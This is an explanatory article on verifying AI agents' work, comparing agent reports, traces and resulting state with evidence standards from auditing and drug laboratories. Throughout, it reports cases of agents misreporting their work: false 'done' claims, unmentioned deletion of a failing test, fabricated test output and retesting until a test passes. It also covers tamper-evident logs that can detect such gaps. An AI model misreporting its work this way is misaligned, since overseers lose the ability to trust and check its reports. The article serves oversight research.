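# How AI agents show their work: reports, traces and evidence that a delegator can check

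## What an agent hands back and what checking it means

An AI agent is a language model with access to software tools that let it read and change files, run commands and operate a web browser. People use agents to repair programs, gather information, place orders and write research reports. The person who gives an agent a task (the delegator) often does something else while it runs. Afterwards, the delegator has to decide whether to accept the result, based mostly on what the agent hands back.

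A developer whose application fails with errors about missing database tables might pass the fault to a coding agent and return to four things: a message that the fault is fixed, a diff (a line-by-line display of what changed between two versions of a file), a test result with no failures, and a log hundreds of entries long. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a real session about the same kind of fault. The agent added calls to a routine that was supposed to create the tables, and reported that the tables would now exist before other parts of the program looked for them. It had really added the calls, but when the user restarted the server, the same errors came back. The agent looked at the routine again only after the user objected, and found that the routine discarded every chunk of database code because each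 chunk began with a comment. Restarting the server exposed the mistake, whereas reading the message could not have done so and a glance at the new calls probably would not have either.

Delegators see least of an agent's work, and depend most on what it hands back, when it runs unattended for a long time. How long they stay away varies widely. When the AI company OpenAI released its cloud coding agent, tasks took between 1 and 30 minutes, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025). *Managing agent sessions*, from the code-hosting company GitHub, now tells users of its Copilot agent that they can close the laptop while a cloud session keeps running. Long absences were still the exception at the start of 2026. The technology news site The Decoder reported figures from the AI company Anthropic showing that its coding agent Claude Code worked unattended for a median of about 45 seconds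 at a time. The longest 0.1% of stretches grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026.

### Narration, record and state

A model only produces text. The harness is the software around it that turns some of that text into action. When the text calls for a command, the harness runs the command, returns the output to the model, and records both. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for people who test agents, separates the transcript of a run from its outcome. If an agent writes at the end of a run that it has booked a flight, that claim is part of the transcript, while the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

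Narration, the record and the state are three separate things. Narration is whatever the agent writes: a plan at the start, progress notes along the way, and the report, which is the agent's account of its own work and usually its final message. The record is the trace, the ordered log of messages, tool calls and results that the harness captures. The state is the actual condition of the files, databases, accounts and running programs afterwards.

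Any two of these can disagree. In one of the sessions that Yang and colleagues examined, the agent reported that a list of pending tasks had grown from 6 to 14, although the directory listing in its own trace showed 10. A statement that the trace contradicts is an overclaim. In another session, the agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result to a branch and reported "Done". It had done all of that, but the delegator wanted the changes in a particular pull request (a proposed code change that others review before it joins the project), which tracked a branch in a different copy of the repository. In a third session, the agent pushed a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy", but the health result, though real, was for the previous version.

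An agent's log can also differ from what actually happened. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched people use Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. One participant asked for food from a restaurant, read in the log that the agent had added three items to the cart, and believed it, but the cart held only two.

An agent's progress messages can be unreliable partly because the model writes them from whatever is in its current context. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that this context may include checklists and summaries of earlier attempts as well as fresh tool output. It also relays a practitioner's story of an agent that resumed an interrupted job with nearly every item on the task list ticked but no changes in its working copy of the code. The agent took the existing ticks as evidence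 of finished work, ticked the remaining items and declared the job complete without modifying a file. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends checking such claims against the system that owns the state. For a database migration, that means inspecting the resulting structure of the database and a test against an isolated copy, along with the migration file.

In actual products, narration and record are less clearly separated. A trace contains the agent's own messages, and a faithful copy of a message proves only that the agent wrote it. GitHub's session logs show Copilot's internal reasoning alongside the tools it used. Narration can also look like a record. *Antigravity bug*, a complaint on a Google developer forum, describes a walkthrough document from Google's coding platform Antigravity that included lines of test output. According to the user, no tests had run and the agent had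 written no files. This is one person's report of one failure, but it is a reason to ask where a block of test output came from. Anthropic's teaching material recommends the literal output that Claude "ran and pasted", which also appears in the session transcript and in the automatic checks attached to the pull request. Those two copies are stronger evidence than the pasted one, because the agent does the pasting itself.

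Delegators meet seven main kinds of evidence, meaning anything they can inspect or rerun that bears on whether a claim is true.

| Kind | What it is | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | A prose account of what the agent did and found | The agent |
| Diff | The lines that differ between the old and new files | Version-control software comparing the files |
| Test output | The text that a test program prints as it runs | The test program, sometimes by way of the agent |
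| Citation | A pointer from a sentence to a file, a passage of the log or a web page | The agent picks it; the target exists separately |
| Screenshot or recording | An image or video of the screen during the run | The harness or a browser tool |
| Trace | The ordered log of messages, tool calls and results | The harness |
| List of side effects | An inventory of lasting changes to files, data, accounts or the outside world | The changed systems, or the agent if nobody queries them |

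Companies bundle these differently. OpenAI had Codex return its changes with citations to terminal logs and test outputs. GitHub puts a link to the session log in every commit (a saved set of changes) that its agent makes, so reviewers can see the steps behind each change. Side effects are the least well covered. Claude Code saves checkpoints so that users can undo its work, but Anthropic warns that these capture only changes made through the agent's file-editing tools. If the agent deletes a folder with a shell command, users can't restore it from a checkpoint, even though the command appears in the trace.

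A person still has to decide whether to accept the agent's work. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* tells delegators to check the agent's pull request thoroughly before merging it. If the project requires approvals, the delegator's own approval does not count towards the required number.

### Errors found and confidence gained

Evidence can be accurate without supporting the conclusion that the delegator wants to draw. In *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion*, Gao (2026) assessed reported facts and verdicts separately. In an experiment on thirteen tasks, correctly reported facts did not always yield the verdict that the task asked for. In a further study, all 122 labels that the systems delivered were correct, but sixteen responses misreported facts. A delegator who checks only the facts or only the verdict can miss errors in the other.

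*Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure of how well a display of evidence works. It defines verifiability as the expected agreement between the reviewer's judgment of an output, *s*, and the truth about it, *y*. This is written E[*A*(*s*, *y*)], where *A* is some measure of agreement such as accuracy. The definition is a good start because it ties checking to the truth and ignores how satisfied the reviewer feels. It has two weaknesses for the purpose here: it leaves out the time checking takes, and where most work is correct, a reviewer who accepts everything unread will agree with the truth most of the time.

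Verification is better defined as the number of errors found per unit of reviewing time. False reassurance can be mistaken for verification. It occurs when a reviewer becomes more confident in the work, or more likely to accept it, without finding correspondingly more errors.

Suppose that an agent finishes 100 tasks and gets 20 wrong and, for simplicity, that reviewers never reject correct work. With display A, reviewers catch 16 of the 20 errors, so they accept 84 tasks, of which 4 (4.8%) are wrong. With display B, they catch only 8 but feel surer of their judgments. They accept 92 tasks, of which 12 (13%) are wrong. Display B is still better than no review, which would let through 20%. Moving from A to B halves the number of errors caught, but because reviewers accept more work with more confidence, a delegator may well think B is the better tool. Nobody can see the 13% error rate without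 already knowing which tasks are wrong.

A would be correct on 96% of the tasks and B on 88%, a gap that looks modest. Someone who accepted all 100 tasks without checking them would score 80%.

The comparison also depends on how long the review takes. If reviewing the whole batch takes five hours with either display, reviewers catch 3.2 errors an hour with A and 1.6 with B. If B takes only two hours, they catch 4 an hour with it, more than with A, but still accept the same 12 wrong tasks. The rate should therefore be reported alongside the share of accepted tasks that are wrong. Which of the two should weigh more depends on how much harm a missed error does, and a fault in a payment system does more than a clumsy sentence in a draft. If reviewers can also reject correct work, those rejections need counting too, since a reviewer who rejected everything would catch all 20 errors but throw away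 80 good results.

A display can give false reassurance even when every item in it is true, as the 225 passing tests were. Yang and colleagues use the similar phrase "false assurance" for what a reader gets from relying on a false or unsupported claim. Tests are a common source of false reassurance because the agent often writes them together with the code. Wang and colleagues argue that such tests are no longer independent evidence, and that the user now has to check whether they match what the user meant.

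### Completeness against reviewability

An agent can hand over the full record of its work so that the delegator doesn't have to rely on a misleading summary, but that record is long. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) draws on SWE-chat, a public collection of 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. The sessions contain 355,942 tool calls and 41,622 written responses by agents, or about 61 calls and 7 responses per session. A delegator can read the responses in a few minutes, but following 61 calls and their results is closer to redoing the job, and some sessions are far longer than average.

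Completeness is how much of what happened a record contains. Reviewability is how easily a person with limited time can use the record to find an error. Past some point, making a record more complete makes it less reviewable. Google (2025) clearly favored reviewability when it launched Antigravity with the slogan "Verify with Artifacts, not logs". It argued that scrolling through raw tool calls is tedious, and offered task lists, plans, screenshots and browser recordings that users could check at a glance. But someone or something has to choose what goes into the shorter version, and in Antigravity the agent generates it. In their studies, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that a list of steps detailed enough to expose errors overwhelmed people, while a summary of the overall process could hide a mistake in carrying out one step.

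Links from a summary into the trace help a delegator check the claims an agent makes. They help less with omissions, because if something happened in the run but is missing from the report, the report has no sentence to attach a link to.

The same question applies to longer reports. In *Software Delegation Contracts*, Schmalbach (2026) had coding agents do small tasks under different instructions. Reports averaged 769 characters after an ordinary request and 2,716 when the instructions required a full set of evidence, including remaining risks and a checklist for the reviewer. Reviewers rated the evidence in the fuller reports as more sufficient, but the reviewers were language models, and Schmalbach did not measure reviewing time. All 64 runs also passed hidden tests, which the agent never saw, so there was no failed work for a reviewer to catch. The study can therefore measure only how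 well supported a report seems, not verification in the sense above.

Each kind of source covers only part of the problem. Standards from auditing and laboratory work show what those professions require of a record, but contain no measurements of agents. Technical documentation shows what a harness captures, and so how complete a trace could be, but not whether anyone opens it. Comparisons of reports with traces can measure how often an agent's report departs from its trace. Yang and colleagues found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of 435 reports. Such comparisons can't settle claims about things the trace doesn't record, and the researchers had to leave 56 of 395 disputed claims unclassified because the logs did not establish the relevant state.

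Independent re-testing checks the resulting state more directly, at least for behaviour that somebody thought to test. In a citation audit, which is a similar check for research reports, a checker opens the cited page and sees whether it supports the sentence. Public repositories contain many pull requests and show which ones people merged and how fast. But a merge shows only that someone accepted the work, and people accept more work when they are falsely reassured as well as when the work improves.

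Controlled experiments are the best way to measure errors caught, time spent and confidence together, because the experimenter knows in advance which outputs are wrong. But they tend to be small and somewhat artificial. In the final experiment by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, people using a new display were faster and more confident but not meaningfully more accurate. It had twelve participants, who all worked for a large technology firm. Half of the outputs were wrong by design, and participants had a soft limit of five minutes for each. Several said they would not put in that much effort in everyday use. Interviews and observation are better for learning what people do when nobody has told them to look for mistakes. In an earlier study by the same group, one participant noticed that the agent was taking prices from somewhere other than the official website, said this rather defeated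 the purpose, and decided to trust it anyway.

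## Standards of evidence in auditing, laboratories and code review

Auditors, laboratory scientists and programmers judged other people's work from records long before AI agents existed. Regulators have specified which records auditors and laboratories must keep and what counts as evidence. Code review has fewer binding rules, but researchers have measured how many errors it finds.

### What auditors accept as evidence

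A company's managers prepare its accounts, and an outside auditor checks them and gives an opinion on whether they are fair. In the US, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for audits of listed companies. A separate board, the IAASB, writes the International Standards on Auditing (ISAs), which many other countries use. National regulators such as Ireland's IAASA publish the ISAs with local additions.

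The PCAOB's *AS 1105* requires auditors to obtain evidence that is both sufficient and appropriate. Sufficiency is the quantity of evidence, and riskier items need more. Appropriateness is its quality, meaning its relevance and reliability. Getting more evidence of the same kind doesn't make up for poor quality, so an agent that says ten times that a fix works has given no better evidence than if it had said so once.

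Evidence is relevant if it bears on the claim being tested. IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 500* (2023) gives the example of an auditor who establishes that a company's inventory exists but still doesn't know what it is worth. Similarly, a health check on the previous version of a live service is not relevant to whether the new version works.

The reliability of audit evidence depends largely on its source. The PCAOB ranks evidence from a knowledgeable independent source above evidence from inside the company, originals above copies, and evidence that the auditor obtains directly above evidence obtained indirectly. Managers have an interest in how the accounts look, and anyone who passes a document along can select, alter or misread it. Auditors therefore redo calculations and company procedures themselves, and write directly to third parties such as banks. They also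 question staff, but answers alone are never enough to conclude that a control works. By the same standard, an agent's answer that it ran the tests is not enough on its own, and a delegator who runs them gets direct evidence, though only of what they cover.

A recent addition to *AS 1105* addresses a problem similar to pasted test output. Companies often give auditors electronic information that came from someone else, such as a customer's order. The auditor must now find out where it came from and how the company received and processed it, and test either whether the company modified it or whether the company's controls over it work. The requirement covers fiscal years beginning on or after December 15, 2025, according to WICPA's *PCAOB publishes guidance related to audit evidence amendments* (2025). IAASB (2026) has proposed a new version of the international standard, ISA 500, with stricter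 requirements for evaluating relevance and reliability, but IAASB's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) schedules the final text for late 2027.

### Records that an outsider can follow

The PCAOB's *AS 1215* requires auditors to keep working papers from which an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the job could understand what the team did, when, and with what results. The papers must also identify who did the work and who reviewed it. An agent is like both the company being audited and the auditor, because its report makes claims that somebody else has to check and its trace has to serve as the working papers.

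Auditors can't meet this requirement just by initialing the steps in an audit plan. They also need supporting documents, as the PCAOB explains in the background material to its *AS 1215*. The agent that inherited a ticked task list and declared the job complete would have failed here. If auditors identify information about a significant matter that contradicts their conclusion, they must keep that too, along with a record of how they responded. An agent's report would meet this second requirement if it mentioned the test that failed twice before passing, and what changed in between.

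IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 230* (2023) calls it "neither necessary nor practicable" to document every matter considered, and auditors may leave out superseded drafts and notes of preliminary thinking. For large audits, it suggests a summary of the significant matters with cross-references to the supporting papers. The PCAOB requires such a summary. Auditing therefore balances completeness against ease of review by using a short document that refers readers to a longer one, and the writer of the short document must include the bad news.

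Audit papers written after the work are likely to be less accurate than those written during it. The PCAOB cut the time auditors have to assemble the final file after releasing their report from 45 days to 14 (Federal Register, 2024). After that deadline, they may add to the file if they include a name, a date and a reason, but they may not delete anything from it.

### Testing in two directions

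To find out whether a company has recorded sales that never happened, an auditor picks entries from the sales ledger and looks for the shipping document behind each one. Auditors call this vouching. Vouching can't reveal a sale the company left out of the ledger, because there is no entry to pick. To find missing sales, the auditor starts with the shipping documents and looks for the matching ledger entries. Auditors call this tracing (unrelated to an agent's trace), and AccountingTools' *Tracing definition* lists detecting omissions among its uses.

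The PCAOB's sampling standard, *AS 2315*, states that sampling recorded items will not reveal omitted ones. The auditor has to sample from a source that includes the omitted items. For unpaid bills missing from the accounts, one such source is the list of payments the company made after year-end.

Suppose an agent reports that it fixed a rounding error in an invoicing program and added a test for the error, and that all 48 tests pass. Its trace contains 60 tool calls. A delegator who checks the report against the trace finds the edit, the new test and a final output showing 48 passes, so every claim is true. If the delegator instead starts from the trace and lists every call that changed something, they also find that the agent deleted an older test that kept failing, which is partly why all 48 tests pass, and upgraded a library that other programs share. The report mentions neither the deletion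 nor the upgrade.

Checking the report against the trace took three lookups. Checking the trace against the report meant going through 60 calls, although the delegator could skip those that only read files. This difference in effort is a good reason to expect even diligent reviewers to catch false claims more often than omissions. The trace may also be incomplete. If a command started a program that changed a remote database, the trace may show only the command. To find that change, the delegator has to start from the database, just as the auditor starts from later payments.

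### How many items to check

Auditors rarely examine everything. If a share *p* of items is wrong, one randomly chosen item is correct with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* of them are all correct with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance that *n* checks catch at least one error is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If 5% of items are wrong, a reviewer needs to check at least 59 random items to have a 95% chance of finding an error. The number needed rises steeply as errors become rarer.

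| Share of items wrong | Checks for a 90% chance of catching one | Checks for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11 | 14 |
| 10% | 22 | 29 |
| 5% | 45 | 59 |
| 1% | 230 | 299 |

To be 95% confident that the error rate is below a given limit, an auditor must find no errors in a sample of about 3 divided by that limit. McGraw Hill's *Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance* agrees with this formula, putting the true rate at 1.0% or less when an auditor finds no errors in 300 items. If the auditor finds three errors in the 300, which is 1% of the sample, the table can only put the true rate at 2.6% or less. The inspector general's office at the US housing department (HUD OIG, 2011) has its auditors aim for 90, 95 or 99% confidence that the error rate is below 5 or 10%, and accept no errors in the sample.

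A sample large enough to catch one error can still miss most of the others. If 50 of 1,000 citations are wrong, 59 random checks will find about three of the 50. That is enough to show that the batch needs more work, but a delegator who corrects those three and accepts the rest leaves about 47 errors in place. The formula is also meant for large batches. If a single report has 20 claims and one is false, checking *n* of them finds it with probability *n*/20, so a 95% chance requires 19 checks, and it is simpler to check all 20.

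The calculation also assumes that the checker recognizes every error they see. The PCAOB warns that an auditor can examine every transaction and still miss a misstatement. If a reviewer notices only half of the errors they look at, the 59 checks give a 78% chance of catching at least one, and reaching a 95% chance takes 119 checks.

Checking neighboring items together can miss clustered errors. Suppose 100 agent runs make ten claims each, and every claim is wrong in five of the runs, so that 5% of claims are wrong, as before. A random sample of 60 claims from the whole collection will include at least one error more than 95% of the time. Six complete runs picked at random also contain 60 claims, but the chance that they include a bad run is only about 27%. An older edition of the international sampling standard, reproduced in Chartered Accountants Ireland's *Auditing and Assurance Standards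 and Guidance*, rules out selecting blocks of neighboring items for most purposes because items in a sequence tend to resemble each other. However, reading a whole run is the natural way to understand what an agent did. A delegator who knows where errors concentrate, say in database migrations, can do better by treating those tasks as a separate group and checking more of them.

The formula no longer applies if the audited party chooses the sample. AUASB, which sets auditing standards in Australia, requires that every item have a chance of selection. If 50 of an agent's 1,000 checks failed and the agent showed the delegator only 59 that passed, the probability of seeing a failure would be zero rather than 95%. An agent can also bias the sample without meaning to, by linking to the sources it found easiest to cite, and a reviewer can bias it by always opening the first link. Under the Australian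 standard, items that the auditor can't check by any suitable means count as errors. Delegators could treat dead links and missing logs the same way.

### Laboratory records

Laboratories that test drugs follow stricter rules for making records. *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), summarizes them with the acronym ALCOA. Data should be attributable to whoever produced them, legible, contemporaneous, original (or a true copy) and accurate. Under the FDA's older rules for laboratory studies, scientists keeping paper records had to enter data promptly in ink, with a date and a signature or initials. To correct an entry, they had to leave the old one readable and give a reason for the change. The FDA also objects when staff write results on scrap paper, copy them into the notebook and discard the scrap, even if the copy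 is accurate.

The regulation 21 CFR Part 11 applies these requirements to electronic records. The software must record each entry, change and deletion in a secure, time-stamped audit trail, independently of the person making the entry. A change must not hide what was there before.

By these criteria, a trace is a far better record than a report because it is recorded as the work happens, ties each result to the call that produced it, and usually keeps the tool's output in its original form. But a trace meets the standard only if nobody can change it unnoticed. An ordinary text file on the agent's own machine doesn't guarantee that, so some harnesses use tamper-evident logs.

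An auditor can discard preliminary notes, but a drug laboratory has to keep its failed tests and needs a documented scientific reason to exclude any of them. The FDA prohibits "testing into compliance", which means testing more samples until one passes. An agent can do much the same by rerunning an unreliable test until it succeeds and reporting only the last result. That result is real, but the delegator needs the earlier ones to interpret it. The two professions' rules work fairly well together for agents. The harness can keep everything, as a laboratory does, and the agent can report what matters and where to find the rest.

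### What human code review finds

In code review, a programmer reads a colleague's change before it becomes part of the project. *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review* (Bacchelli and Bird, 2013) compared what people at Microsoft wanted from review with what they got. Programmers and managers most often named finding defects as the main purpose. Of 570 review comments, only 14% concerned defects, and many of those were small logical slips. Another 29% concerned improvements to the code, such as making it more readable. Reviewers' main difficulty was understanding the change and the reasons for it.

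Review comments can't show how many defects the reviewers missed, so researchers need code with known faults to measure this. In *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review* (2013), Edmundson and colleagues hired 30 developers to examine a small web application with seven known security holes. None of them found all seven, and more experienced reviewers were not necessarily better.

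Reviewers seem to find more defects when they read slowly and review small changes. *Best Kept Secrets of Peer Code Review* (Cohen et al., 2006) examined about 2,500 reviews at Cisco and advised reviewing no more than 200 to 400 lines at a time. When reviewers went faster than about 450 lines an hour, they found fewer defects per line than average in 87% of cases. The study came from a company that sells review software, and some of the fast reviews may have been of easy code. *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (Kemerer and Paulk, 2009) had better controls. It analyzed exercises in which developers reviewed their own programs. Review speed affected the share of defects removed even after allowing for the developers' ability. At 200 lines an hour or less, reviewers caught more than half of the defects in code.

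At 200 lines an hour, a 1,000-line change takes five hours to review, and many defects may still get through. Human teams have partly avoided this problem by keeping changes small. In *Modern Code Review* (2018), Sadowski and colleagues reported a median of 24 changed lines at Google. An agent can write 1,000 lines in minutes, so the time it takes to write code no longer limits how much its delegator has to read.

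### Where the comparison with agents fails

The professional rules rely partly on fear of punishment. The PCAOB can fine auditors or bar them from the work, and Part 11 requires written policies that hold people responsible for what they sign, expressly to deter falsification. Deterrence does not always work. CAQ's *Select Auditing Considerations for the 2016 Auditing Cycle* (2016) reported that the PCAOB issued an alert that year about auditors improperly altering their papers in connection with inspections. An agent has no licence to lose, and whoever accepted its work still answers for it. An entry that names the model and version is attributable only in the sense that people can trace a fault to that model.

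A bigger difference is the effort it takes to produce written evidence. IAASA ranks written evidence above spoken evidence, giving the example that minutes taken at a meeting are more reliable than somebody's later spoken account of it. A person needs effort to write detailed minutes, and more to forge a consistent set. An agent can produce a page of reasoning, a completed checklist or a plausible test log with almost no effort, whether or not it did the work. Its written account of its own work therefore deserves roughly the weight of an oral answer. Auditors also gain assurance when separate sources agree, but a summary, a checklist and a walkthrough from the same agent are all one source.

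The rule about the experienced outsider also depends on the reader knowing the field, but many delegators hand over a task because they couldn't do it themselves. A trace that would satisfy an expert programmer may be useless to the owner of a small shop who asked for a website.

Automation also makes an agent's work easier to check. The PCAOB allows auditors to test every item when they can automate the procedure effectively, and software can compare each number in an agent's report with the tool output in its trace. The delegator can also rerun much of an agent's work with little effort, which is seldom true of a laboratory experiment. Ranking evidence by its source carries over to agents better than any rule about the form or length of a record. Results from the delegator's own reruns rank highest, followed by records the harness captured, and then by what the agent wrote.

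## Traces and the tools for viewing them

Harnesses usually build a trace out of spans. *A²E* (2026), which presents a system for auditing agents, describes a span as an operation with a start time, an end time, a status and some context. Each call to the model or to a tool is a span. A span usually has a parent, the operation it belongs to, so the spans of a run form a tree with the whole run at the top. If the harness saves content as well as timings, each span also includes the operation's input and output.

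Suppose a hotel's booking program charges guests for one extra night, and the manager asks an agent to fix it. A full trace of the run might contain twelve spans.

| Span | Operation | Parent | Seconds | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whole run | None | 0–47 | The manager's request | The report |
| 2 | Model call | 1 | 0–4 | The request | Call to read the pricing file |
| 3 | Read file | 1 | 4–5 | Pricing file | Nights = departure − arrival + 1 |
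| 4 | Model call | 1 | 5–11 | Everything so far | Call to remove the "+ 1" |
| 5 | Edit file | 1 | 11–12 | The new line | File saved |
| 6 | Model call | 1 | 12–15 | Everything so far | Call to run the pricing tests |
| 7 | Run tests | 1 | 15–22 | Pricing tests | 11 passed, 1 failed: same-day stay costs nothing |
| 8 | Model call | 1 | 22–31 | Everything so far | Call to set a minimum of one night |
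| 9 | Edit file | 1 | 31–32 | The new line | File saved |
| 10 | Model call | 1 | 32–34 | Everything so far | Call to run the pricing tests |
| 11 | Run tests | 1 | 34–41 | Pricing tests | 12 passed |
| 12 | Model call | 1 | 41–47 | Everything so far | The report |

The report reads: "Fixed. Guests now pay for the right number of nights, all tests pass, and existing bookings are unaffected."

The trace confirms that the agent changed the calculation and that 12 tests passed after its last edit. The order matters because an edit after span 11 would mean the tests had passed on an older version of the file. The trace doesn't confirm that all tests pass, since the agent ran only the pricing tests. It also doesn't support the claim about existing bookings, because the agent never looked at any. Whether guests now pay for the right number of nights depends on the hotel's own rules and on whether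 the website is running the new file, and the trace covers neither. The trace does show that same-day guests are now a special case, which the report leaves out.

A span that ends without an error shows only that the operation finished. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) points out that a success code from a web service is no evidence that the answer was correct, and that an outdated memory retrieved at step 3 can cause a failure at step 18. Errors can also be easy to overlook. In Claude Code traces, the main span for a tool call never gets an error status, according to Anthropic's *Monitoring*. If the tool fails, the error appears on a child span. Traces can also be long. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) gives 64 spans for a representative run of one agent and a few hundred for larger runs.

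### A common format, mostly without content

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that sets common formats for telemetry, the data that software emits about its own operation. Its draft conventions for generative AI name an agent's whole run `invoke_agent`, a model call `chat` and a tool call `execute_tool`. With shared names, a viewer from one company can display a trace from another company's agent.

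By default, the conventions leave out most of what a delegator would want to read. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* advises against recording instructions, inputs and outputs unless the user opts in, because they are often large and sensitive. Tool arguments and results are also optional. Under these defaults, the booking trace would lose its last two columns, so the manager could see that the agent ran the tests twice, for seven seconds each time, but not how many passed. For production systems, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content separately, with its own access controls, and putting a reference to it in the span.

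The OpenTelemetry conventions for generative AI are unfinished. They moved to their own repository in June 2026 and still had no official release by August 21, according to Wang (2026) in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*. Under OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, existing tools are also supposed to keep using their older version of the conventions by default, so two tools can both follow the conventions and still use different field names. *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026) adds that a standard format does not guarantee that a trace contains the links needed to diagnose a particular failure.

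Support also varies by product. According to OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call*, Copilot in the code editor VS Code exports full traces, Codex exports log events and metrics, and Claude Code has traces in beta. Claude Code's tracing is off until someone enables it. *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions* (2026) notes that OpenAI's toolkit for building agents has tracing on by default. Whether a delegator can consult an exported trace therefore often depends on a setting chosen before the run.

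### What a public session log contains

Some platforms keep much more. Anyone can open the session logs of GitHub's cloud agents on public repositories. *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) covers 635,886 of these sessions, nearly all of them Copilot runs, from 40,565 popular projects up to September 29, 2026. It includes both failed and successful sessions. Each log contains the prompt, the agent's reasoning text, each tool call with its arguments and result, and the number of tokens (the units of text that models process) used at each step.

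The logs hold 75.6 million entries and 28.5 million tool calls, or about 46 calls per logged session. Developers often send the agent back to the same task, so the average task has about 78 calls. File operations, such as viewing and editing, make up 40% of calls, and shell commands another 37%. Shell calls are harder to review because one command can run a whole script.

Even these logs have gaps. The averages imply that about 11,000 sessions, just under 2%, have no log entries. The session record doesn't name the model in 25% of sessions, and it often lacks the instruction file or comment thread the agent was given, although these may appear in the log. GitHub's website also shows an abridged log, so a delegator who opens it there sees less than the researchers did.

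### What gets lost

Some tools mark what they leave out of a trace, so the reader at least knows what to ask for. When Claude Code users turn on recording of tool content, the program cuts each item at 60 KB by default and inserts a note saying so. A marker likewise replaces any hidden prompts. A cut that removes the end of a long test log may also remove the line with the number of failures.

Trace data can also go missing without any sign. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, if Claude Code can't reach the server that collects its telemetry, it keeps working and by default drops the data without an error message. If the process is killed, any unsent data is lost too. Companies that run many agents may also keep only a sample of traces to save storage, so the trace a delegator needs may not exist.

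Claude Code puts the spans of a subagent (an agent that the main agent starts to handle part of a job) under the tool call that started it, so the reader can follow the delegation in one tree. By contrast, *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes a system in which five agents each write their own log, so the reader has to join the logs to follow one request.

The reasoning in a trace is often incomplete as well, since some model providers return only a summary. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, left raw reasoning out of their recording system, partly because providers may forbid customers to log it. Missing reasoning is probably the least serious loss for checking a result, since reasoning can help explain an edit but can't establish that it works.

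A harness can also fail to record events it handles itself. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang et al., 2026) found this in SWE-agent, a widely used research harness that accepts one tool call at a time. When the model sent several at once, the harness rejected the reply, asked for a single call, and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. With one model, the records of 19 out of 28 runs lacked rejected replies of this or a similar kind. The records looked complete, and the researchers noticed the gaps only because they had kept a separate log outside the harness.

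### Logs that reveal later changes

An append-only log lets its writer add entries but not change or delete old ones. A hash chain makes violations of that rule detectable. It relies on a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint that changes if even one character of the text does. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a system for controlling what agents may do, builds its chain as follows:

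1. The software numbers each new entry.
2. It combines the previous entry's hash, the new number and the new content, and computes the hash of all three. For entry 7, with content *c*₇, this is *h*₇ = *H*(*h*₆, 7, *c*₇).
3. It stores *h*₇ with the entry and uses it in computing *h*₈.
4. To check the log, someone recomputes every hash from the beginning and looks for the first mismatch.

If somebody later changes "1 failed" to "0 failed" in entry 7 of the booking trace, the recomputed hash no longer matches *h*₇. They could replace *h*₇ too, but then *h*₈ would be wrong, and so on to the end. Somebody with full control of the log could recompute the entire chain, so the operator regularly deposits the latest hash in a place where the operator can't alter it. A rewritten chain won't match the deposited copy. The system in *aiAuthZ* hashes a fingerprint of the sensitive content instead of the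 content itself, so an operator can erase old content without breaking the chain.

Bindschaedler and colleagues published their deposits on a public blockchain so that two companies in a dispute would not have to agree on a trusted third party. They grouped events into batches, combined each batch's hashes into one, and published only that. In tests, the system detected every edit, deletion and reordering, and publishing cost $2.30 per 100,000 events. Its designers explicitly do not promise that every event reaches the recorder, and the system can't guarantee that anything written after an attacker takes over the machine is true.

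Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to aider, a coding agent, and tested it by making the agent's harness write false records. In 14 runs the harness left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it inserted a sentence the model had never produced. The chain verified in all 28 runs, since nobody had changed the records after the harness wrote them. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives a constructed example in which a signed and chained log lists three emails with attachments, while the company's mail server shows four from the agent's account. The log passes every integrity check but can't show who sent the fourth email.

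Catching such falsehoods requires a record from a second source. Dai and colleagues logged all traffic between harness and model, and every process that ran, from outside the harness. They then checked this log and the harness's own record against each other. With rules fixed in advance, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. In another experiment, the harness wrote a false test result in its own record and also sent it to the model, so the log of model traffic was wrong too. The log of processes still contained the test program's failure code, which exposed the false result in all 11 runs. The tasks lasted at most seven minutes, but the result is strong evidence that who writes a record matters more than how well it is sealed. None of the sixteen agent frameworks the researchers examined kept a record that an outsider could check without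 trusting the framework.

A hash chain would show the hotel manager that the harness originally wrote "12 passed". That could help in a later dispute over who broke the booking system, but it would not help the manager decide whether the fix is right.

### Viewers designed for developers

OpenTelemetry's walkthrough uses the Aspire Dashboard, a free viewer. The dashboard displays the tree of spans. If the agent recorded content, a second view shows the prompts, responses and tool calls as a conversation. Charts of response times and token use help developers estimate costs and find slow steps. Honeycomb, a company that sells monitoring software, offers a timeline that groups spans by conversation, as long as every span includes the conversation's identifier.

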